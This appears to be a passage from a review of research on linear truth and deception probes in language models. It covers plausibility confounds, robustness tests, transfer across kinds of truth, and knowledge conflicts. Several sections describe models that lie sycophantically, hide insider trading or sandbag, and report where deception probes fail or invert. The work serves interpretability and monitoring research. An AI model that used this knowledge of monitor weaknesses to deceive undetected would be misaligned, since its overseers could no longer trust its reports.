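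The models' activations were also organised partly by plausibility. A model can represent plausibility even when there is no fact to represent, as in "The teacher bought the laptop", which names no particular teacher. A truth probe could easily pick up plausibility if the false sentences in its training set describe absurd events, such as a whale digging up termites. False sentences about ordinary events are a better test. The True-False set includes "Alan Turing invented the power loom", which is false but plausible because people do invent machines.

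Plausibility can also interfere with judgments of logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For instance, "some dogs are cats" follows from "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs". People are more likely to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the same effect in ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, so their study is really about truth and validity.

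Qwen2.5-32B had the following accuracy when it judged validity without first writing out its reasoning.

| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The size of the content effect is the average of the two gaps, (39.1 + 30.5)/2, or about 35 percentage points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a cause by computing a validity direction, which is the average activation before the model answered "valid" minus the average before it answered "invalid". They computed a truth direction in the same way from statements that the model called true or false. The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely. With a similarity of 0.6, a true conclusion that moves the activations by 1 along the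 truth direction also moves them by 0.6 towards "valid". Directions from two other tasks had much lower similarity to the validity direction, between −0.17 and 0.13.

Further tests support this explanation. Content effects were larger where the two directions were more similar, and adding the truth direction to the activations could flip a validity judgment. Shifting the activations by the average difference between the two tasks cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 35 points to 7 without lowering its accuracy.

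The overlap can't fully explain the content effect. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning, its content effect fell to about 10 points, but across the models, writing out the reasoning did not significantly change how similar the directions were. The researchers took their directions just before the answer, where the model is about to endorse or reject something in both tasks, so part of the overlap may come from the endorsement. If the overlap is also present earlier, a truth probe applied to a model's reasoning would partly respond to whether the argument looks valid.

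### A floor from the words alone

*How High Is 0.6?* tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from wording. It trains a classifier on the words and short letter sequences in each statement, with no access to the model, and treats the result as a floor. The score that counts is the share of the remaining room that the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, the score a classifier can get from wording alone, is near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. But it is 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons, because the words for the two numbers determine which is larger. A probe that scores 0.99 on those comparisons therefore shows almost nothing about the model.

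The results are very different when the probe and the words-only classifier are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. After training on number comparisons, the words-only classifier scores 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the best probe scores 0.97. The probe therefore closes (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the words-only score and a perfect score of 1. The probe's lead is just as large when both are trained on cities and their negations and tested on negated translations.

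This is strong evidence for the defenders, and not every probe passes this test. The same study examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and income level from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. For truth, the comparison with a words-only classifier rules out wording but not familiar pairings, because such a classifier cannot learn which Spanish and English words usually go together. The transfer from number comparisons is the more convincing result, since familiar pairings are unlikely to help in comparing sixty-one and seventy-four.

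### Changing the wording without changing the meaning

A truth signal should also survive changes in wording that leave the facts alone. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests this on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets: the True-False set, TruthfulQA, and two sets of exam-style questions, OpenBookQA and MMLU. For the last three, the researchers joined each question to a right or wrong answer. They then altered the text automatically in several ways:

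- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- negation, with the labels reversed
- unusual word order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- machine translation into French or Spanish

Earlier studies trained a probe on ordinary text and tested it on a different kind of text. If the probe fails, the activations may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they may separate them along a direction the probe hasn't learned. To test the first possibility, the researchers trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. They used a linear probe, Azaria and Mitchell's network, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether a statement is true.

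They measured how unusual each altered version was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For each model and dataset, the researchers fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes more unusual. The table shows the slopes for the neural-network probe.

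| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-7B | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
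| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Nearly all the slopes are negative, and the researchers conclude that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to the training data. Gemma-3-4B is an exception, since none of its slopes differs from zero by more than about one standard error. Llama-3.2-1B is hard to compare with the others because its AUROC on the unaltered True-False set was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall.

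The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, has the steepest slopes, although its AUROC on the unaltered True-False set was the highest of the Llama models, at 0.98. Two features of the method make this hard to interpret. Each model's perplexity comes from the model itself, so if the same typos raise perplexity less in one model than in another, the same fall in AUROC can produce a steeper slope for the first model. The researchers also tried the same six layers in the 8B and 70B models (16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from last and the last), which leaves out the whole middle of the 70B model's 80 layers.

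The drop in AUROC also depended on the type of alteration. In Llama-3.1-8B, typos, stray punctuation and odd word order lowered AUROC roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more, even though it hardly changed perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the only cause. Translation errors may have contributed.

The researchers interpret weaker separation as a sign of fragile knowledge, but the altered text may just be harder to read. A typo in "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" could make the element's name unrecognizable, or change the number and make the statement false. The researchers repeated the MMLU test using only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, and AUROC fell about as steeply as before. But the model had answered the clean versions of those questions, so the result doesn't show that it could still understand the altered ones.

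P(True) gives some evidence on this point. In Llama-3.1-8B it declined at least as steeply as the neural-network probe on all four datasets, as one would expect if the text had become harder to read. In the 70B model it declined much less: the slope on the True-False set was −0.37, compared with −1.53 for the probe, and on MMLU −0.92, compared with −5.30. The larger model could often still judge the altered statements when asked, so it had not lost the knowledge, but the knowledge had become harder to detect in the activations at the end of the statement.

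The practical problem for monitoring is larger than these slopes suggest. The study trained each probe on text with the same kind of damage as its test text. A developer who trains a probe once on clean sentences would also be relying on the direction staying the same when the text is damaged.

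## Testing the probe on other kinds of truth and harder questions

A probe that handles new wording may still work only on simple facts about the world, so researchers test whether it transfers to other kinds of statement, such as moral judgments, sums and flattering lies. Shortcuts rarely transfer this way, as the words-only classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* showed. Good transfer is therefore evidence of a shared signal, but poor transfer is harder to interpret.

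### How a probe can miss a general direction

Suppose the first number in a model's activations is higher for true statements on every subject, by 1 on average. The second number is also higher for true statements about cities, by 3, but has nothing to do with truth in medicine. Both numbers vary independently within each group, following a bell curve, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A difference-of-means probe trained on cities learns the direction (1, 3). With bell curves of equal width,

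AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On medicine the gap is 1 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 + 9) ≈ 3.04, so d is about 0.33.

| Direction | AUROC on cities | AUROC on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), learned from cities | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| (1, 0), the general direction | 0.92 | 0.92 |

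The probe trained on cities nearly fails on medicine, even though another direction works well on both cities and medicine. That direction does slightly worse on cities than the one the probe uses, so training on cities alone doesn't select it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reported in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which the model was honest or deceptive. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports in which a model may hide insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then split the role-play activations into principal components and let the probe use only about 15 of them. With its weights still fitted to role-play data, the probe reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the 0.936 and 0.869 of probes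 trained on those datasets.

However, Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new sets to choose the components. When a language model chose them from descriptions of the role-play data alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also avoided using the new sets by taking components from the responses of two small Llama models playing characters such as a fact-checker and a spin doctor. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. So a usable direction may exist where a probe fails, but it can be hard to find without labels for the new kind of case.

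### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of truth to ones that work for a single kind. They tested this with a collection called FLEED, named after the initials of its five kinds of truth.

| Kind | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
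| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": this is not wrong. | The same action: this is wrong. |
| Definitional | Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O. | Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂. |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each kind of truth except the ethical kind. For that one, the researchers adapted 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset. Most statements appear as an assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact", and the probe takes the average activation over the reply as input.

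Two further sets contain lies. For the sycophantic set, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who favoured one answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. They paired each such reply with a case in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched in only 8.5% of cases.

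In the expectation-inverted set, statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection follow an instruction to play a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label the false statements as honest, because the user asked for them, and the true statements as lies.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement, and probes trained on one FLEED kind worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, reached 0.99 on empirical facts. The researchers had chosen the layer and the type of probe by how well they transferred within FLEED, which may slightly inflate these results. The same probes reached only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. On three older deception benchmarks, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, only some probes worked.

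The labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 there, and one that tracked whether the statement suits the request would have an AUROC near 1. The probe's AUROC was 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on the inverted set and tested on FLEED scored about 0.28, so it had picked up some information about literal truth but tended to rank false statements above true ones.

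Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets together. It did about as well on each set as the best individual probe, and they conclude that general truth directions exist despite the poor transfer. This conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, as with the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a probe can combine several narrow directions into one that works on every set in its training data. They acknowledge this possibility, and it could explain why steering with the general direction failed to make answers more truthful. Second, the combined probe has to give high scores to true statements in FLEED and to false statements in the inverted set, so it cannot be detecting agreement with the world in both. If it relies on a single signal, that signal would be better described as "suits what the user asked for", which is closer to plausibility in context than to truth.

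The transfer within FLEED is stronger evidence, since those probes had never seen the kind of truth on which they were tested.

### Measuring how similar two probes are

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their directions. Ying and colleagues argue that this is misleading because activations vary very little along most directions. In their data, fewer than 100 or so of the 8,192 dimensions mattered much. They use a version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction:

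cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

For example, two probes might have directions (1, 5) and (1, −5), with activations whose variance is 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 ≈ −0.92, which makes them look almost opposite. Weighting each axis by its variance gives (1 − 0.0025)/(1 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.995. The weighted cosine is the better guide, because the second axis hardly affects the scores and the two probes would rank nearly all statements the same way.

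A straight-line fit on the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC between the sets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe separates its own set almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores closely follow its scores will separate that set too. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on the new set, so it can explain transfer between known kinds of statement but can't predict transfer to a kind that nobody has labelled.

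The result weakens the popular argument that low ordinary cosines between probes indicate separate truth signals. Most of the ordinary cosines in Ying and colleagues' data were near zero, including some between probes that transferred very well.

### Removing one direction at a time

To look for directions at both ends of their proposed range, Ying and colleagues developed a procedure called Stratified INLP (the last letters stand for iterative nullspace projection). It has two stages:

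1. Train a probe on all the sets together and call its direction v, scaled to length 1. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing x with x − (x · v)v. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.
2. Once the shared directions are gone, do the same with each set separately.

The first general direction correctly classified between 85% (logical statements) and 100% (insider trading) of each set, and the next few also worked on every set. After the researchers removed the general directions, probes trained on one set still did well on that set but were close to chance on most others. The researchers had therefore also found directions that work for only one kind of statement.

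The procedure gives firmer evidence for narrow directions than for general ones. Each "general" direction comes from a probe trained on all the sets, so it could again be a combination of narrow ones. If every set has several narrow directions, the procedure could produce several such combinations. Even a narrow direction that works only on definitions may reflect how Gemini writes false definitions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such quirks.

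In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a different erasure method, to remove everything a linear probe could use to classify one FLEED kind. New probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own statements, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased. When they fitted a simple model of shared directions to these results, it gave most weight to directions that three to six sets have in common. On this account, Llama has few truth directions specific to one kind of statement and no dominant direction that covers them all.

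Post-training seems to change how well a probe trained on some kinds of truth works on others. The researchers trained probes on the four non-ethical FLEED kinds and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the chat versions, which have been through post-training. The researchers suggest that this separation between sycophantic lies and the other kinds may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence so far is only correlational, and in the Qwen models the separation appeared only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

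### Facts that take several steps to check

The FLEED statements are all about equally easy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses six factual tasks that make statements harder to check but all rely on the same knowledge of which cities are in which countries.

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
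| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Check a list of two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count in a list of five | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Count for two countries in a list of six | The same, with a number for Germany and one for Greece |
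| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The researchers trained a probe for each task at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On F0 to F3, the probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onwards. On F4, the AUROC peaked at about 0.82, and only in later layers. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model only needs to check whether both are in the country, so the drop probably marks the point at which it has to count. The probes could also detect the truth of arithmetic statements only in later layers, and true and false statements formed clearly separate groups only for single operations. False sums are wrong by at most 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough to spot them.

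Probes transferred even less well to the harder tasks. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 scored 0.82, so the F3 probe missed information that was there. A probe trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3, perhaps simply because the model had not worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. The researchers didn't check whether the model could answer these questions, so the results don't show whether it lacked a truth signal or just didn't have the answer. The harder statements are also longer. The other three models, a smaller Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, had similar trouble with counting.

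The study also helps to explain the earlier dispute about negation. A probe trained on F0 was already nearly perfect at layer 4, yet between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated statements in F1 was close to 0. In later layers it classified them correctly. The researchers measured how much of the truth-related variation each of the two directions from *Truth is Universal* explained:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction |
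|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 and after | falling | larger of the two |

*Truth is Universal* had examined this model family at layer 12, where the two are equal. The researchers therefore think its two-dimensional picture describes one stage of a transition across layers. Early layers represent whether the city and country belong together, and the effect of "not" appears in later layers. A probe placed too early would then measure something close to how familiar the pairing is.

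### Asking the model to judge the statement

In the experiments above, the model read each statement without being asked whether it was true. The same researchers also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and recorded the activations at the end. The new truth directions had low ordinary cosine similarity to the old ones, and for F0 to F2 the two were almost at right angles. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to city facts. For a probe trained on A1, the average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0. A probe trained on A2, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. Counting remained difficult. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from the counting tasks to the simple facts.

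In control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. A nonsense opening ("Green table running bright") or a neutral one ("Read the following sentence") changed the directions somewhat but didn't improve transfer. Dropping the word "Answer" while keeping the question brought the directions back close to the originals. So the question alone isn't enough, and the effect depends on reading the activations where the model is about to reply. A probe could succeed there by detecting that the model is about to output "yes". Such a probe would work equally well for cities and sums, but a developer would learn little more from it than from the model's own answer.

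### One signal or many

Other researchers have tested transfer between whole tasks, usually with probes that predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used ten datasets and four Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that probes worked best when applied to the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, probing there instead of at the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

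Most of the probes that Orgad and colleagues trained did better than chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat a simple measure of confidence, the lowest score the model had given to any token in its answer. This doesn't prove that the probes were detecting confidence, but it removes the main reason to think they were detecting anything more. It is a serious problem for anyone trying to separate truth from plausible text, because the signal that transfers may mostly track likelihood. Probes did beat this baseline when transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, and the researchers conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truth signals.

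Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion with seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Part of their evidence is that ordinary cosines between probe directions were mostly below 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and correlated only moderately with transfer (r = 0.59). Ying and colleagues' criticism applies to this evidence but not to two other results. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially every time. They also used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best combination of the six separate probes' directions, and it still did worse than a probe trained directly on that dataset. If each of the six had contained a large share of a general direction, some combination should have recovered it, though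 there could still be a general direction that all six missed.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed each direction from just 50 questions. A direction from school science questions helped pick the right answers in related exam subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. In the smallest Llama and Qwen models they tested, the ordinary cosines between such directions were below 0.15. They infer that models store factual correctness and truthfulness separately. But the direction might also have failed on TruthfulQA because it partly tracked which answer sounded familiar.

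Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, make the best-known case for a single truth signal. They first reproduced the usual failure of probes to generalize. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which come from three task types not used in training.

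| Model | Best probe | Asking the model | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 70.5% | 64.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 73.9% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 59.1% | 64.3% |

The probe's accuracy rose as it was trained on more types of task. Adding more examples to each dataset barely helped, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if narrow training hides a general truth direction, because each new task makes another shortcut useless to the probe.

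Even so, about 70% is well below the near-perfect transfer between simple facts, and in the 13B model the probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than asking the model directly. The choice of test tasks also weakens the result. In three of the eight datasets, the task is to choose the best ending to a story or sentence, and the "correct" ending is the more plausible one. In two others, a summary is correct if it matches an article in the prompt. A probe that works on all eight may be detecting whether an answer is good in a broad sense, which includes being plausible.

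Some of the disagreement arises because the studies got their wrong answers from different sources. Liu and colleagues mostly supplied them, by picking a wrong option at random or having a GPT model write one. Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues used the tested model's own mistakes. The model had already assigned those answers a high probability, so likelihood is much less useful for telling them from correct answers. This second kind of test is harder and closer to how people would use a hallucination detector.

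Larger models may not develop a single truth signal. Earlier studies found that truth directions for simple statements became more consistent with scale, but *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports the reverse for deception. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.854 on a set based on the MASK benchmark in a 4-billion-parameter model. In a 27-billion-parameter model it scored 0.222, which means its predictions tended to be backwards. Choosing a better layer for the new set didn't help.

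The results favour a general truth signal of limited scope. In models with several billion parameters or more, the same direction appears to track truth across simple statements whose truth the model can recall, even on subjects as different as word definitions and fictional characters. There is no comparable evidence that it does so for multi-step problems, the model's own mistakes or lies told to please a user.

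### What a broad probe promises for a new kind of case

A developer might respond by training a probe on every kind of statement and lie available. The probe's accuracy on new examples of those kinds is a poor guide to its accuracy on a kind missing from the training data. The developer can estimate that better by leaving out one kind at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. In Liu and colleagues' results for logistic regression on Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy was 79% when the training data included examples from the test datasets, and 69% when they included nothing from the same type of task.

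Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt. Suppose the probe succeeds on the missing kind in all n of these tests. If the n kinds were a random sample of everything the model will encounter, then at 95% confidence the share of kinds on which the probe fails could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26% for ten kinds, as in the ten sets Ying and colleagues studied, and 16% for 17, as in the 17 task types Liu and colleagues collected. The real uncertainty is larger because researchers choose datasets that are easy to label, and a new kind of deception by a model is not a random sample from those datasets.

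A probe that transfers very well in every direction among the five kinds of truth in FLEED can still do barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, so a developer who tested it only on FLEED would have good reason to call it general and would be wrong. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as varied as possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed". In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ten examples per dataset were nearly as useful as 800, so a developer who can label only a limited number of examples should choose new kinds of case over more of the same kind.

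## Testing statements that contradict the context

Most of the probes described so far were applied to statements that stood alone. In practice, a statement usually follows other text, some of which may be false. For example, a user might write "The capital of Australia is Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" to a model that has learned that the capital is Canberra.

Researchers call a disagreement between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge a knowledge conflict. The model could represent the disagreement itself, which answer follows from the prompt, and which answer is true.

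| Capital named in the prompt | Statement to judge | Conflict with stored knowledge? | Follows from the prompt? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital is Canberra. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | The capital is Sydney. | No | No | No |
| Sydney | The capital is Canberra. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sydney | The capital is Sydney. | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two columns are identical when the prompt is accurate, so only false prompts can distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what follows from the prompt.

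### Which answer the model gives

Whether a model repeats a false statement from the prompt or gives the fact it has stored can depend on details that have no bearing on the truth. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts that stated a false capital. Larger models tended to give the stored capital more often, though model families differed a lot. Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 29% of the time when the question came straight after it, and 93% when about 128 tokens of text on plant cells came in between. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points.

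How often models follow a false context also depends on how researchers write it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results that seem to contradict each other. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers swapped a single name in a passage. In the other, models followed the context 96% of the time when it was a fluent passage supporting the false answer.

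Some models may be copying the prompt without weighing it as evidence. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models prompts that named a false capital for a country, in several wordings. The 1-billion-parameter model adopted the false capital in 48% of cases after a plain statement, but in only 17% when the claim was attributed to the country's president, and in 4% after a statement that the city had recently become the capital. News of a change is better evidence than a bare assertion, so a model that weighed evidence should have shown the opposite pattern. The plain statement has the wording closest to the question, which would make copying easier. The 8-billion-parameter model adopted the false capital in at most 2.4% of cases under any wording. But it followed false prompts about Olympic gold medallists in 65% to 77% of cases, probably because it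 had learned those facts less well.

### Probes for disagreement

*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a model's activations reflect a conflict between the context and its stored knowledge. The researchers gave Llama3-8B questions, each with a passage that either supported or contradicted the model's stored answer. A logistic regression probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, to predict which kind of passage the prompt contained. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% in layers 13 and 14. Llama2-7B showed the same trend. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language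 Models* and got about 80% accuracy at layer 13.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which answer the model would choose when the passage contradicted its stored knowledge. That probe improved until about layer 16, and they suggest that the model detects the conflict first and resolves it later. The evidence for this order is weak, because both probes improved gradually over many of the same layers.

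It is also unclear whether the first probe detects a conflict with a stored fact. The main dataset, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a real passage with another name of the same type and leaves the rest unchanged. A passage about Canberra might then place Sydney on Lake Burley Griffin. The probe could be detecting unlikely text, because the new name doesn't fit the rest of the passage. A useful control would be to swap names in passages about events after the model's training, where the model has no stored answer to contradict.

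A probe that detects conflict should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Bae and colleagues trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested them on programming prompts, some of which falsely said that a Python function had been removed. Accuracy was mostly near 50%, but it reached 80.65% in the 8B model, where the probes transferred best in layers 18 to 21. They conclude that models begin to develop a general representation of conflict as they get larger.

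*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such peaks. Yen trained a probe on NQ-Swap with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then gave the model biographies containing a wrong year and told it to split each one into separate claims and correct any mistakes. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the wrong one in 62. At the last layer, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98, which looks like excellent transfer.

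But 95% of random directions at that layer had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. The two groups of claims probably differ in several large ways, so a random direction will often separate them, with either group scoring higher. After correction for the 21 layers tested, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only under two of the three methods Yen used to draw them. The result was stable when the model generated the claims again, but this can't show that a peak reflects a shared conflict signal, because any fixed direction would give stable results.

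Two passages in the same prompt can also conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, report that such conflicts can be detected in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, at depths that depend on the type of conflict. But the Llama model answered correctly in only 24.8% of the cases that required reasoning from conflicting premises, and the best of the seven models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did so in 44.3%. Evidently, a model can have information about a conflict in its activations and still fail to resolve it correctly.

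### Copying and recall

Researchers have traced the competition between the two answers to individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work independently, and their outputs raise or lower each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). A few attention heads in its later layers strongly favoured the false answer from the prompt, which they attended to and copied. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, strongly favoured the stored fact, but did so by attending mainly to the false answer and lowering its logit.

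An invented example shows how this can help the true answer. Suppose recall gives "Canberra" a logit of 4, copying gives "Sydney" a logit of 7, and no other token matters. The probability of "Canberra" is

1/(1 + e^(7 − 4)) ≈ 0.05

If a suppressing head lowers the logit of "Sydney" to 5, the probability of "Canberra" rises to 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, even though its own logit stays at 4.

Disabling both suppressing heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, but even with the heads active, the model rarely gave the stored fact. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirmed that GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B have specialised heads, and that they favour the stored fact mainly by suppressing the competing answer.

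*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that these heads suppress copying in general, not only false answers. If so, they would also suppress "Canberra" when the prompt correctly names Canberra, and the suppression would not be evidence of a fact check. The heads may also not have fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory switched roles after a slight change in how much the two conflicted.

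In the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. They measured this with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. A high probability for "Sydney" may only mean that the model is repeating the user.

### How a premise moves a truth probe

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth probes respond to what comes earlier in the prompt. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B. Each prompt contained one or more premises followed by a statement to judge. In one set, the premise described a picture that was not shown to the model, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and the statement was "The children are wet". The other set used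 school science questions, whose answers the model might already have learned.

The prompt called each premise either correct or incorrect. In other versions, the researchers removed the premise, swapped in an unrelated one, or replaced its letters with random ones. The table shows the average probability of truth from logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B. The probes were trained on prompts that called the premise correct.

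| Statements | Supporting premise, called correct | Supporting premise, called incorrect | No premise | Contradicting premise, called incorrect | Contradicting premise, called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A relevant premise shifted the probe's score substantially in the expected direction. Scores from probes trained without premises shifted the same way, but less. The researchers found no layer where a probe was unaffected by the premises and still did better than chance.

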